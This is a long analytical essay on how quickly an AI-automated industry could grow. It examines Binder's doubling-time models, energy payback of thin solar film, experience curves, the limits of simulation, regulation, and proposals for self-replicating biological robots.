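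A critic of Forethought's note objected that cheap robots would make energy and raw materials far more expensive, because robots need both to build factories. A co-author replied that the estimate already includes the cost of resources. That reply is fair at today's prices, but the estimate doesn't cover the price rises that a boom would cause. Binder's transition model handles this better, since no industry in it can use more steel or power than the others make.

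During the first few years, chips seem more likely to cause delay than land or ore. A commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion* noted that many people expect slow growth in chip production to limit the rest of industry. Binder, writing as djbinder, answered that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs and that manufacturers can make up for long lead times by building more capacity. He granted that his data might hide a bottleneck inside a broader industry, and that computing costs 1,000 times higher than he assumes could slow growth considerably until they fell.

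### Slow adoption

Even very useful inventions can take decades to raise productivity, often because firms have to reorganise around them. Juhász, Squicciarini and Voigtländer study one case in *Technology Adoption and Productivity Growth*: mechanised cotton spinning in France, which moved the work from people's homes into factories. Nobody had run a factory of that kind before, so firms that bought the machines still had to learn how to organise the work.

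Binder expects human-level AI to spread faster, because hiring it would be more like hiring skilled workers than installing a new technology. He points out that firms and households have adopted generative AI faster than they did the personal computer or the internet. A speaker in Epoch AI's *AI in 2040* says the roadblocks people predicted don't seem to exist so far.

That evidence comes from software, which a firm can start using in an afternoon. The French mills are a closer parallel to automated factories, because the first owners of those factories would also have to learn how to lay them out and run them. But not every old firm would have to adapt, since new firms could build automated plants from scratch. In Binder's simple model, even a small automated sector overtakes the rest of the economy within about twelve years. Slow adoption therefore seems likely to cause a delay of several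 years at most, unless the new firms depend on old ones for something essential.

### Regulation and competition between states

Governments could slow the build-out through ordinary permit and safety rules. Going by Binder's table, if new rules lengthened the average construction delay from six months to a year, the first doubling of energy production would take about a year and a half longer, and later doublings would be slower too.

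Binder argues that stopping the build-out altogether would be much harder. If one American state banned the robots, the factories would go to another state. If the United States held back and China didn't, China would soon have a far larger industrial base. Even if both agreed to stop, they would have to prevent every other country from importing or developing the robots and AI, and the reward for breaking the agreement would keep growing. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian states would have an advantage in the build-out, and could lose the race to human-level AI but still win the industrial one.

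The simple model adds to the worry because a seed investment of 0.1% of American GDP is about $30 billion a year, which many governments could afford. A government that could buy the equipment wouldn't need the support of a large economy to build an automated industry.

But that condition gives other countries some power to stop it. Only a few countries make advanced chips, and an agreement among the suppliers could hold for years without every government's consent. Governments can also restrict AI quickly, as the United States did in 2026 when, Binder mentions, it temporarily put export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its release. Steelworks and power stations are hard to hide, so rivals would have time to respond.

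Binder overstates how fast a lead would grow at the start. He says a two-year head start in a doubling economy means four times the production. That is true once output doubles every year, but in his model energy production can't double in the first two years. The early leader would pull ahead sooner in machinery and metals, which matter for weapons, so the pressure to compete would still be strong. But it wouldn't force every government to act in the first few months, so there would be time to reach an agreement.

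### Why some economists expect small effects

The economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add little to growth over the next ten years. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025), he bases this on a version of Hulten's theorem, in which the productivity gain is roughly the share of tasks affected multiplied by the average saving on each. He estimates that AI could profitably do only about 5% of tasks within ten years, which would raise GDP by around 1% (MIT Sloan). His upper limit for productivity growth over the decade is 0.66% (The Living Library, *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*). Together, the 5% and 0.66% figures imply an average saving of about 13% on those tasks.

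Making a task cheaper can't save more than the task originally cost, so even if AI did that 5% of tasks for free, the gain would be only about 5%. Anyone who expects a much larger effect has to explain how AI will take over many more tasks.

Acemoglu also gives a reason to think it won't do so soon. In his abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he says the early evidence comes from tasks that are easy to learn, while in harder ones the right decision depends on context and there is no objective measure of success to learn from. The same problem came up in the case for an AI plateau, and much of engineering management seems to be hard in this way.

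Uneven progress would reduce the gains further. *奇跡か伝説か?*, a Japanese blog post (himaginary, 2025), summarises a working paper that adds up AI's effects across industries. Where productivity rises quickly, prices fall, and the industries that improve least come to make up more of the economy. This is called the Baumol effect, and it is strongest when people can't easily switch from one kind of product to another and when workers and capital are slow to move between industries. Similarly, in Binder's transition model, the slowest essential industry, energy, determines when the whole economy has doubled.

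Not all economists agree with Acemoglu. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* notes that many others, including academics, forecast immense effects. Binder objects that Acemoglu in effect assumes AI will stay at its 2023 abilities for ten years. This is a fair criticism of the forecast as a guide to the 2030s, but Acemoglu wasn't trying to describe the world after human-level AI, and his argument bears mostly on how long it will take to reach that level.

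It also leaves out the mechanism behind an industrial explosion. Hulten's theorem gives a one-off gain from doing existing tasks more cheaply. If machines can make more machines without human workers, output keeps growing after those savings end, because each year's machines add to the next year's production. Acemoglu's 5% of tasks is far too small a share for machines to do this.

The Baumol effect could still keep GDP growth modest after human-level AI arrived. If steel and electricity became almost free, people might spend most of their income on the few services that still needed a person, and GDP would mostly measure those services. Industry could grow many times over while GDP rose much less. Binder therefore measures growth in physical output and does not convert it to GDP.

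## How greater intelligence could become better industrial technology

Binder's doubling times of around a year are for machines that engineers already know how to build. For industry to double in weeks, AI would have to invent much better machines, and factories would have to make them in large numbers. How quickly this could happen depends on how much of the work is thinking rather than waiting for physical processes to finish.

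### From a design to a working factory

Suppose an AI has an idea for a much cheaper electric motor. It first works out the theory and sketches a design. Nearly all of this work is thinking, so an AI that thought faster or better could cut it from months to hours.

Next, the AI simulates the motor. A smarter AI can write a more efficient simulation and skip the cases that don't matter, though each run still takes computing time. Engineers understand magnetic fields very well, so simulation can settle much of the design. Simulation helps less if the motor uses a new magnetic alloy and nobody knows how the alloy ages.

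Finding out how an alloy ages takes an experiment. Better thinking can get more out of old measurements, but it can't make the alloy age faster. Engineers often heat a sample to speed up ageing, but they first have to check that a hot sample fails in the same way as one in normal use.

Then somebody has to build a prototype, test it and usually redesign it several times. If this takes n rounds, the total time is

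T = n × (d + b + w)

where d is the time to redesign the motor, b is the time to build it and w is the time to test it. Suppose these take two months, one month and three months, and the motor needs five rounds. Development then takes 30 months. An AI that redesigned the motor instantly would save ten of them. An AI that redesigned it no faster than people do, but got it right in two rounds, would save 18. Good judgement can therefore be worth more than speed. Many ordinary copies of an AI could also save rounds by testing several designs at once, if they had enough workshops.

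Some faults appear only when a factory starts making motors by the million. If one motor in 10,000 has a certain fault, the factory has to make about 30,000 motors for a 95% chance of seeing it once. A better mind might predict the fault from theory. If it can't, it has to wait until the factory has made enough motors for the fault to appear, though it might then find the cause after one failure instead of ten.

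Mines involve some of the longest waits. A critic of Forethought's note cited typical times of more than ten years from exploration to finding the mine feasible, 1.8 years for planning and permits, and 2.6 years for construction. AI could probably save the most time during exploration, by reinterpreting old surveys and choosing better places to drill, but construction would still need excavators and concrete.

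### Experience curves

Manufacturers get better at making things as they make more of them. An experience curve describes how the cost of each unit falls as cumulative production grows:

cost = starting cost × (N / N₀)^(−b)

N is the number made so far, N₀ is the number made by the start, and b measures how steeply costs fall. The cost halves after every 1/b doublings of N.

The price of solar panels per watt has fallen more than 200-fold since 1976, while total installed capacity has grown more than 100,000-fold, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on how AI could speed up research. That is about 7.6 halvings of the price over 16.6 doublings of capacity, or an average price drop of about 27% per doubling.

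Davidson and Hadshar had no reliable data for robots, so they collected estimates for other products. The last column of the table converts their figures into how much the cost falls with each doubling.

| Sector | Doublings needed to halve the cost | Fall in cost with each doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | 1 to 10 | 7% to 50% |
| Hardware | 1 to 2.5 | 24% to 50% |
| Energy | 2 to 10 | 7% to 29% |
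| Other industries, mostly electrical | 2 to 5 | 13% to 29% |
| Farming | 2 to 10 | 7% to 29% |
| Whole economy | 3 | 21% |
| Computer chips | 0.2 | 97% |
| Robots (ARK Invest, without raw data) | 1 | 50% |

If robots take half as much work and equipment to make, they can multiply twice as fast. On this basis, Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the growth rate of robots would double with every one to five doublings in their number. For the whole economy, the figure is three doublings. At that rate, if the first doubling takes a year, eight doublings take 4.1 years, compared with eight years at a constant growth rate. It would take about that many doublings, 8.4, to get from today's power use to the output of solar panels covering all the Earth's land.

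The table mixes two kinds of estimate. The figures for chips, farming and the whole economy count doublings of research spending, not of units produced, so Davidson and Hadshar have to assume that spending on robot research doubles whenever the number of robots does. The difference between the two measures is large for chips. A commenter, relying on an AI model's answer, estimated that transistor costs fall 20–30% with each doubling of production. At that rate, it takes two or three doublings of production to halve the cost, and chips are no longer an exception.

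It is also hard to tell whether production makes costs fall. If production grows at a steady rate, any cost that falls steadily over time will also fall steadily with production, whatever the cause. Davidson and Hadshar, for example, say that the world's stock of robots last took six years to double, and they guess that robots become twice as efficient every one to four years. That would mean the cost halves in less than one doubling of the stock, faster than almost anything else in the table. Part of that improvement probably comes from better chips, batteries and motors made by other industries. Building robots faster wouldn't by itself speed up progress in those industries, though an automated economy would be expanding them too.

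Construction delays weaken the inference further. In section four's one-product economy, where construction takes six months, making equipment eight times cheaper would raise the growth rate less than fourfold. The growth rate would rise in proportion to the fall in equipment costs only if factories also took less time to build.

### Whether a better mind learns more from each machine

Experience curves show how costs have fallen as people learned from production. In 2025 a commenter on Forethought's note suggested that superhuman AI would need fewer doublings of cumulative production to halve a cost, because it could learn faster and would need fewer experiments.

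One of the note's co-authors expected a one-time gain. If AI learned ten times as much as people from each experiment and each robot built, it would reach any given price with a tenth as many robots. For example, the number of robots would start doubling every month at 10 billion robots instead of 100 billion. After that, costs would fall with each doubling as before.

The commenter replied with a thought experiment in which wealthy parents pay a group of mediocre ten-year-olds to make robots. If intelligence gives only a one-off advantage, the children should match Tesla's price and quality after making ten times as many robots, and then keep improving at Tesla's rate. The co-author conceded that the children might never make a working robot, or that their price might stop falling while it was still extremely high.

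That suggests people might at some point find robot designs too complicated to improve further, while superhuman AI could continue down the same curve.

The co-author still doubted that AI would follow a permanently steeper curve, because its advantage would have to keep growing. An AI that at first learned ten times as much as people from each robot would end up learning more than 1,000 times as much. The commenter thought such ratios were possible and gave the example of a rope bridge that has to carry 100 men. Modern engineers can use physics and precise measurements to build one at the first attempt, while an ancient culture might have needed about a thousand failures. The co-author accepted the example and added that superhuman AI might discover methods of developing technology that improve on human ones as much as the scientific method improved on trial and error.

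The rope bridge is good evidence that theory can replace much trial and error. But engineers got that theory from centuries of measurements, many of them on structures that failed. The example therefore suggests that greater intelligence would bring large gains where the science already exists, as it does for bridges, and smaller gains where someone still has to make the measurements.

The dispute affects the date when industry could cover a planet less than it might seem. The table compares five cases over eight doublings, with the first doubling taking a year. Human designers halve the cost every three doublings. In the ceiling case, the cost stops falling once it has halved. In the one-off case, AI learns ten times as much from each new machine, and in the steeper case, the cost halves every one and a half doublings.

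| How technology improves | Time for the eighth doubling | Time for all eight |
|---|---|---|
| It doesn't | 1 year | 8 years |
| Human designers with a ceiling | 6 months | 4.9 years |
| Human designers without a ceiling | 10 weeks | 4.1 years |
| AI with a one-off gain | 5 weeks | 2.6 years |
| AI on a steeper curve | 2 weeks | 2.6 years |

The last two cases take the same total time because the one-off gain arrives early, when doublings are slow and there is the most time to save. The steeper curve overtakes it only near the end. The match depends on the numbers chosen, and a much steeper curve would bring the total closer to one year. But in these examples, superhuman learning saves at most about three years over human learning, and even a ceiling on human designers adds less than one.

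The one-off case also counts only what AI learns from new machines. The co-author estimated that, at the changeover, doubling production would be like increasing it 20-fold. If AI learned more only from new robots, a doubling would be like an 11-fold increase. To reach the equivalent of 20-fold, AI would also have to learn ten times as much from the records of robots that people had already built. If it could do that before the first doubling, all eight doublings would take about 1.9 years.

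All these totals assume that factories can use each lesson immediately. If the eighth doubling took two weeks, factories would have two weeks to build the machines, see how they failed and change the design. Any fault that took a month to appear would by then be in several generations of machines.

Real companies offer a partial test. The commenter predicted that car makers' experience curves would have somewhat different slopes. The co-author replied that such differences could be temporary, since companies start with different technology and learn different amounts from each car. Long records from many companies could help settle whether the differences last. But no car company has had a superhuman designer, so the records couldn't show how one would learn.

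### Many fast copies instead of better minds

Technology could keep improving even if the quality of AI's thinking plateaus. One forum commenter guesses that human civilisation without AI would need 100 to 1,000 years to develop fusion power and large engineered organisms that could do industrial work. AI with ordinary engineering ability might get there in five weeks to ten years just by thinking faster, which implies a speed-up of 100 to 1,000 times.

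The commenter adds that evolution produced the best human minds by blind tinkering, so no barrier can require great intelligence to cross. That seems right but incomplete, because evolution tested its designs in the physical world for billions of years, on vast numbers of organisms at once, which an AI company can't do.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that total research effort would have to grow at least 600-fold over a decade to produce a century's worth of technological progress in that time, because extra research effort brings diminishing returns, as it does in AI research. The paper raises the requirement to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment. In its conservative scenario, AI research effort grows ten-million-fold in the decade after it matches human effort. A later passage gives ten-billion-fold as the low end, which is inconsistent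 with that scenario, but even the smaller figure is a thousand times the 10,000-fold requirement.

Whether that margin is enough depends on how well extra thinking can make up for missing experiments. Economists often describe this with a formula in which L is the amount of thinking and K is the amount of experimental work, both relative to today:

speed of progress = (½ × L^ρ + ½ × K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here ρ plays the same part as in section five's model of automated tasks: the further it is below zero, the less one input can replace the other. If thinking becomes unlimited while experiments stay the same, the first term disappears and progress speeds up by at most ½^(1/ρ). *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* reports a limit of about 30 for AI research with ρ at −0.2, and the formula with equal weights gives 32. Suppose it also describes industrial research:

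| ρ | Greatest possible speed-up | Time for a century of progress |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 32-fold | 3 years |
| −0.5 | 4-fold | 25 years |
| −1 | 2-fold | 50 years |

A ten-million-fold increase in thinking is more than enough to fit a century of progress into a decade if ρ is −0.2, but if ρ is −0.5, no amount of thinking is enough unless experiments increase too. Epoch AI, which the same article quotes, knew of no good estimate of ρ even for AI research. The value for materials or manufacturing is presumably at least as uncertain, so the safety margin for experiments in the 10,000-fold figure, which is only tenfold, looks like a guess.

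Experiments would increase, though, because an industry that doubled every year could also double its laboratories and test rigs every year. If thinking is unlimited in this formula, doubling the amount of experimental work doubles the speed of progress. With ρ at −0.5, progress would start at four times today's speed and reach 32 times today's speed after three years. This works only for experiments that can run side by side, since extra test rigs don't shorten a test that takes a year.

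*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives three other reasons to think experiments won't hold progress back too much. AI could devote the equivalent of millions of years of human research to choosing the most useful experiments and analysing them. It could become expert in many fields at once and apply ideas from one to another. A century of progress could also come mainly from fields that need few experiments, such as mathematics, computer science and computational biology, even if medicine and particle physics made no progress.

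The last reason works for progress on average but is much weaker for industry. A solar factory needs panels, cables, converters and machines to make them. A hundred years of progress in mathematics won't make converters any cheaper unless it leads to a better converter.

Some problems may also need better minds rather than more of them. In another forum post, the writer imagines an AI field staffed only by people with IQs below 90, and thinks its progress would stall however many of them there were. The example of the ten-year-olds suggests the same. The writer adds that if 100,000 copies of an AI stopped finding improvements, they couldn't tell whether they had reached the best possible design or just weren't able to find a better one.

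Checking answers can partly make up for this. A commenter on that post notes that weaker thinkers can solve harder problems if they have a reliable way to reject wrong answers. In mathematics and programming, a computer can check answers at almost no cost, so millions of ordinary copies could try millions of approaches. In industry, the check is often an experiment. Testing a million mediocre ideas for a better steel would take a million samples, while a better mind might need to test only ten ideas. A plateau in quality would therefore slow industrial technology most in the fields where experiments are slowest.

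### When simulation can't replace experiments

The argument from fast copies depends heavily on simulation, because a fast thinker gains little if it spends most of its time waiting for results. Biology is a hard test. The same commenter who expects a century of research to fit into a few years suggests that AI could spend 100 to 200 years' worth of human work on building biological simulators, then use them to design large working organisms with only months of physical experiments. (How fast such organisms could multiply is a matter for the next section.)

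Another commenter objected that some faults in a living system don't appear until it has been running for weeks or months. A programmer can find a bug, fix it and run the new version within hours, but a biologist may have to grow the whole organism again. The flies in this proposal might breed in days, but each attempt would take as long as growing the finished organism and putting it to work.

The reply was that simulation could find most of these faults faster than real time. Physical experiments would mainly be used to correct the simulator, so one experiment could improve thousands of designs.

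The objector answered with the example of a Google DeepMind model that predicts rain from radar maps. If the model had learned only from British weather, it would probably predict American weather badly, and cleverer engineers couldn't fix that because the British maps would lack the necessary information. Even 200 years of studying British weather might not be enough. Similarly, a simulator built on today's biology might fail on organisms unlike any that biologists have measured.

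The defender of simulation answered that a simulation would have to start from basic physics and chemistry, which are the same everywhere, rather than from biological data alone. That does make it different from the rain model. However, it would have to follow enormous numbers of molecules, and the shortcuts that make it fast enough to use need checking against experiments. The disagreement is therefore about how accurate the shortcuts can be and how many measurements they need, and neither side had figures for that.

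Materials fall between motors and organisms in how well they can be simulated. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists materials science and robotics among the fields where good simulations could often replace experiments. This is plausible for a perfect crystal, whose atoms repeat in a regular pattern. It is less plausible for the welds in a furnace wall, because a factory has many welds and each has different cracks and impurities.

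In *All of kokotajlod's Comments + Replies*, the forum users kokotajlod and titotal discussed a more ambitious technology, nanotechnology, and disagreed over whether a million superintelligent AI systems could work it out within a few years. Both accepted that enormous resources might be enough, and kokotajlod found it pretty plausible that if a whole galaxy of superintelligences could do it, a million could too.

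Titotal objected that computing power, like everything else on Earth, is limited, and that building the research equipment could easily take more than a year. New technologies also tend to work badly at first and take a long time to improve. Titotal added that someone in 1600 who predicted that flying machines were at least a century away would have been right.

Kokotajlod thought that person would have said 5,000 years instead, by projecting the slow progress of the time and ignoring acceleration. This is a fair warning against treating past delays as fixed, but it doesn't answer the point about equipment, because progress since 1600 sped up as the number of workshops and laboratories grew.

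kokotajlod proposed spreading the uncertainty over many orders of magnitude of resources. The first tenfold increase might have a 5% chance of being enough, the next a 5% chance if the first wasn't, and so on. Ten increases would then give a 40% chance of success. This rule is a sensible guard against overconfidence, but it makes it look less safe to reason from a galaxy to a million AI systems, since a galaxy has many orders of magnitude more resources than the Earth.

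### What AlphaFold shows about laboratory science

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has already replaced one kind of experiment on a large scale by predicting the shapes of proteins, which biologists otherwise have to work out in the laboratory. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* reports more than 200 million predicted structures and suggests that matching them by experiment would in some ways have taken millions of researcher-years. AlphaFold is a narrow tool without general human ability, so gains of this kind are possible before human-level AI.

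The comparison with researcher-years overstates the gain for science as a whole. Biologists would never have measured most of those structures, because many weren't worth the cost. AlphaFold also learned from structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring. And knowing a protein's shape is an early step towards a drug or an industrial enzyme. Somebody still has to make the enzyme, check that it works and find out whether it survives in a factory tank.

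AlphaFold is therefore strong evidence that AI can remove a bottleneck where good measurements already exist, but weak evidence about how fast a whole chain of development can go. A better test would give two similar laboratories the same staff, budget and equipment, and let only one use AI to choose and interpret its experiments. It would measure how long each took to produce something that a separate factory could make reliably. Counting ideas or predictions instead would favour the laboratory with AI even if most of its ideas failed.

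## How fast the best physically possible industry could double

One objection to doubling times of weeks is that solar panels take one to four years to generate as much energy as was used to make them. If the power supply can't double faster than that, the factories that run on it can't either.

Experience curves can't resolve this objection, because they have no built-in end and eventually imply impossibly short doubling times. The limit has to come from the energy needed to make a machine and how quickly the machine can collect or use energy.

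### Energy payback time

The energy payback time of a power source is the energy needed to build it divided by the power it delivers. Suppose a panel takes 100 megajoules (MJ) to make and produces 10 MJ a day. It repays its energy in ten days. If all its output goes into making more panels, the stock grows at a rate of a tenth per day and doubles in 0.69 × 10, or about seven, days. Nothing that runs on the panels can keep growing faster than this, so

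growth rate ≤ 1 / payback time

Even if energy were the only constraint, payback times of one to four years would therefore limit industry to doubling every eight months to almost three years.

With today's equipment, the objection is largely right. For every industry in the American tables, Binder calculated how long the equipment, including what suppliers use, takes to produce enough to replace itself. He assumed that robots do the work and ordinary solar farms supply the power. Replacement then takes about a month for machine tools, 19 days for steel and ten days for computing, but 1.6 years for electricity. Electricity alone limits growth to 0.64 a year, and the economy as a whole grows at 0.48 a year, doubling in about 17 months.

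But the payback time depends on the panel's design. At a sunny site, a square metre of panel delivers the 40 watts that section two assumed, or about 1,260 MJ a year. If the payback time is one year, making and installing that square metre took about 1,260 MJ. Most of that energy went into material that helps the panel survive 25 years outdoors.

Section four's case for flimsier machines applies even more strongly here. If industry doubled every 16 days, panels more than a year old would make up less than a millionth of the stock, so engineers could leave out nearly everything that is there to keep a panel working past its first year.

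### The least energy that materials need

Making metal from ore requires breaking chemical bonds. The minimum energy this takes is the Gibbs free energy of synthesis, which for most materials is between a few MJ and a few tens of MJ per kilogram. Steel needs at least 6.6 MJ per kilogram and now takes about 13. Aluminium needs at least 29 and takes about 76, although the 76 includes fuel wasted in generating the electricity. The best iron and aluminium plants use only about twice the minimum, and decades of effort have barely improved on that.

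Some materials take much more energy to produce than the minimum, but the gap is hard to close. Burning the sulphur in copper ore releases more energy than extracting the copper takes, so in theory copper production needs no net energy. In practice, miners have to crush about 200 tonnes of rock for each tonne of metal. Titanium makers still use a very wasteful process because every attempt to replace it has failed.

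In Binder's calculations, making every material with the thermodynamic minimum of energy would cut the energy needed to build a power system by a factor of three or four, so better chemistry can't shorten an energy payback time of a year to days. Using less material can save far more energy.

### A solar film built to last a year

Binder's design (section two covers its material needs) looks more like the plastic sheet that farmers spread over soil than like a solar panel. Machines unroll it and staple it to the ground. It contains two layers of perovskite, a family of crystals that absorb light very strongly. Each layer is half a thousandth of a millimetre thick, which is enough to absorb about 99% of the light it can use. Plastic sheets, a moisture barrier and a scratch-resistant coating protect the crystals.

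A square metre of film weighs about 100 grams, roughly a hundredth as much as an ordinary glass panel. Making it takes 4.1 MJ with today's processes, and about half of that goes into making the plastic. At 40 watts, the film generates the full 4.1 MJ in 28 hours.

Building the rest of the power system takes more energy than making the film, so the film needs longer to generate that energy. Cables collect the current from each hectare, and a converter raises the voltage so that thinner wires can carry the power further. Making the cables and converter takes about half as much energy as making the film. A transmission line 1,000 kilometres long adds several times more, because it needs aluminium wire and steel towers the whole way.

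Factories that run at night also need storage. A battery usually takes much more energy to make than it can hold, because the strength of its chemical bonds limits how much it can store and determines how much energy it takes to make its materials. Binder avoids part of this problem by storing energy in iron ore, which takes almost no energy to obtain. His iron-air batteries turn the ore into metal as they charge and let the metal rust as they discharge. They still take 3.8 MJ to build for each MJ they deliver. They return only about 55% of the energy put into them, so the field needs about a third more film.

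On long power lines, storage saves more resources than it takes to build. Batteries beside the solar panels let the line carry a steady current. Without them, the line carries nothing at night and a large peak at noon, and it needs about 2.5 times as much conductor to keep losses the same.

For a line of 1,000 kilometres with storage, the film takes 0.154 MJ per watt delivered, the electrical equipment 0.572 and the batteries 0.174, for a total of 0.90 MJ. Each watt delivers 0.0864 MJ a day, so the system takes 10.4 days to deliver as much energy as was used to build it. With a line of 3,000 kilometres, it would take 28 days. Binder warns against taking the exact numbers too seriously but regards the figure of around ten days as fairly robust, because many different parts contribute to the total.

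### Counting the factories

The 10.4 days include the energy used to make the grid's parts, but not the energy used to build the smelters, rolling mills and chip plants that make those parts. As with the robot factories in section four, this omitted energy matters when growth is fast, because most of the plants are new and have produced little so far compared with the energy used to build them.

For example, a cell for making aluminium that is light enough to last just a year takes about 2.6 million MJ to build. In that year, it produces 810 tonnes of aluminium, which take about 62 million MJ to make. The cell therefore needs to run for about 16 days before making aluminium has used as much energy as building the cell did. Binder calls this its breakeven time.

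If the economy grows at a rate of λ per day, its average machine is 1/λ days old. The energy needed for everything a machine makes is then multiplied by 1 + λ × breakeven time. Aluminium smelting accounts for about 3 of the 10.4 days. At a growth rate of 0.054 per day, including the smelting cells raises those 3 days to about 5.4.

Binder estimated a breakeven time for each of 36 processes. Multiplying each one by the days of direct payback that its process accounts for, and adding up the results, gives 154. The full payback time in days is therefore

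10.4 + 154λ

The growth rate can't exceed one divided by this payback time. At the limit,

154λ² + 10.4λ = 1

and the positive solution is

λ = (−10.4 + √(10.4² + 4 × 154)) / (2 × 154) ≈ 0.054

A growth rate of 0.054 a day gives a doubling time of 13 days. The full payback time is nearly 19 days, and the factories account for about eight of them. Without the factories, the grid would double in about a week.

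Delays lengthen the doubling time a little more, to 16 days. Materials take a day or two to process, and a field finished at sunset produces nothing until morning. Most of the plants would take two to three weeks to build. An aluminium cell or a porcelain kiln would take up to five weeks, because the lining cracks if it heats up too quickly.

| Design | Direct payback with today's processes | Direct payback at the thermodynamic minimum | Doubling time with factories | Doubling time with factories and delays |
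|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power used on site, no storage | 1.7 days | 0.4 days | 6.7 days | 9.2 days |
| Power used on site, with storage | 4.3 days | 1.2 days | 7.3 days | 10 days |
| 1,000 km line, no storage | 12.3 days | 4.3 days | 19 days | 23 days |
| 1,000 km line, with storage | 10.4 days | 3.4 days | 13 days | 16 days |

Leaving out storage helps less than the payback times suggest, because factories that stop at night need more equipment for the same output. Moving materials between plants would also add delays, but Binder finds that the four designs would still double in ten days to about a month even if every step in the supply chain lost 12 days to transport and waiting.

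The doubling time would stay under three months even if the energy estimates were ten times too low. If the factories took ten times as much energy to build, the 154 would become 1,540 and the doubling time would rise from 13 days to 31. Binder gets a similar figure, 32 days, when he assumes that the factories and their suppliers use as much capital as American industry does now. If both the grid and its factories took ten times as much energy to build, the doubling time would be about 81 days.

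### What an energy limit leaves out

These doubling times are the fastest that the energy supply would allow, and they depend on a partly untested design. Binder assumes that the film will convert 25% of sunlight under standard test conditions. Laboratory cells of the same type have reached 28%, but nobody has mass-produced them as sheeting that lasts a year outdoors. A catalyst in the battery also has to last a year, but researchers have run it for only hundreds of hours. If it can't last that long, simpler catalysts would lower the battery's efficiency only from 55% to about 50%.

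The factory figures are less reliable than the film's. Binder had the AI model Claude design the lightest plant for each process and estimate how long it would take to build. In these designs, most of the main plants are one to six times lighter per unit of energy passing through them than similar American industries today. Transport is 19 times lighter, mainly because the designs assume trucks that run around the clock. These are reasonable targets for engineers, but no one has built a plant that meets them.

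An energy limit on doubling time can be loose because it leaves out the other resources that construction needs. Suppose every plant took 168 days to build, as Tesla's Shanghai factory did, and the energy to build it were spread evenly over that time. The formula would still allow the grid to double in about 32 days, but doubling that fast would require 38 plants under construction for every one in operation. There might be enough energy for this but not enough cranes, land and machine tools.

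The American tables also show that a cheap solar film can't make industry double in weeks unless nearly all other machinery becomes much quicker to reproduce. With today's mix of fuels, the industry with the longest payback, oil and gas extraction, would by itself allow growth of 9.0 a year. The economy as a whole reaches only 1.15, because every industry needs equipment from the others. If energy became free and nothing else changed, growth would rise to about 1.5 a year, and the doubling time would fall from seven months to five and a half.

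That will probably be harder than speeding up the power supply. According to a forum commenter's rough estimate, industrial machinery takes about 100 MJ per kilogram to make and handles 1 to 10 watts per kilogram. The commenter infers a doubling time of several months to a year, although a machine handling one watt per kilogram would need about three years to handle as much energy as it took to make. Binder's film delivers about 400 watts per kilogram because it is so thin. A lathe can't be made that thin because it has to be heavy and stiff to cut metal accurately.

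Binder thinks mining and smelting are unlikely to slow growth much, but that robots, vehicles and silicon chips plausibly could, because they need more parts, longer supply chains and more precise manufacturing. Even in his simplified grid, the plant that makes silicon switches has a breakeven time of 151 days, almost ten times that of an aluminium cell, and those switches are far simpler than the chips that run AI. His calculation therefore rebuts the objection about solar panels, but it doesn't show that a whole economy could double in 16 days.

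Once growth stopped, even a grid that lasted only a year could be replaced using about 3% of its annual output, or 11 days' worth.

### Living things that copy themselves

Some organisms copy themselves faster than Binder's grid could. The fastest algae and photosynthetic bacteria double every couple of hours in good conditions. They can't generate electricity, hold up a roof or send energy over long distances, so nobody could run an economy on them alone. Davidson and Hadshar therefore look at animals with brains, which might carry out more complicated work. Fruit fly populations can double in days, while rats, which are stronger and cleverer, take about six weeks. From these examples, Davidson and Hadshar conclude that self-copying machines might eventually double in days or weeks.

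The commenter who estimated the energy needed to make machinery objected that animals eat amino acids and other compounds that other organisms have already made, which is like a factory finding finished parts on the ground. The commenter estimated that this reduces the energy needed to make a kilogram of living tissue to about 1 MJ, a hundredth of the figure for machinery.

Some plants grow quickly even though they make their own food. Duckweed, a tiny floating plant, doubles in 1.3 to 4.5 days. But it is almost all leaf, with no trunk or branches to build, and it takes its carbon and minerals from air and water instead of solid rock. Sunlight can therefore power doubling within days, but the known examples are small, soft and made of elements that don't have to be mined, so factories that need copper or steel can't count on the same speed.

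One proposal would use fast-growing animals as raw material for large ones. The commenter from the last section who hoped to design organisms by simulation suggests starting with 1,000 artificial "fruit flies" that weigh one gram in total and double in number every two days. The aim is 10 billion biological robots of 100 kilograms each. Together they would weigh 10¹² kilograms, or 10¹⁵ times as much as the first flies, so growing that much mass would take 50 doublings, or 100 days. The flies would then merge in groups of 100 million, and each group would reorganise its cells into one large robot over the following weeks, as a caterpillar does when it becomes a butterfly.

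The arithmetic is right, but the flies would need an enormous amount of food. The last doubling would add 500 million tonnes of flies in two days, while farmers worldwide harvest about 55 million tonnes of crops in that time. The proposal allows for feed made with electricity. If a kilogram of fly contains about as much energy as a kilogram of lean meat, roughly 6 MJ, the last doubling would take 17 terawatts even with no losses, which is almost as much power as the whole world uses now. On one terawatt, growth would slow near the end and the flies would take about five months instead of 100 days. That is still very fast, but a large power supply would have to exist before the flies could help build one.

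Davidson's more basic objection to the merging was that metamorphosis rebuilds a single animal, and he knew of no case in nature where millions of separate animals combine into a larger one. Some slime moulds come close, since their single cells can gather into a crawling slug, but the slug is only a few millimetres long and has no bones, muscles or brain. Davidson also noted that bigger and more sophisticated organisms generally take longer to reproduce. Small animals can multiply quickly and large animals can do heavy work, but no known animal does both. A forum user added that merging so many flies could produce too much waste heat.

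Flies would also be hard to control, because a fly's brain has no general way to receive instructions, unlike a computer chip, which can run any program. Designers would have to build the fly's behaviour into its DNA or find some way to steer it. Defenders of the idea suggest giving each fly a microwave antenna so that an AI elsewhere could direct it.

Researchers can already steer flies in simple ways. The Rowland Institute at Harvard's *Rayshubskiy lab “fly microbots” paper published in PNAS* (2025) reports that Sasha Rayshubskiy's team genetically altered fruit flies and guided them with moving images or smells. Groups of flies walked along chosen routes, traced words on the floor and hauled objects that weighed nearly as much as they did. This weakens the claim that flies can't follow instructions, but the experiment relied on reflexes that flies already have, and following a path is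 much easier than fitting a bearing or repairing a pump.
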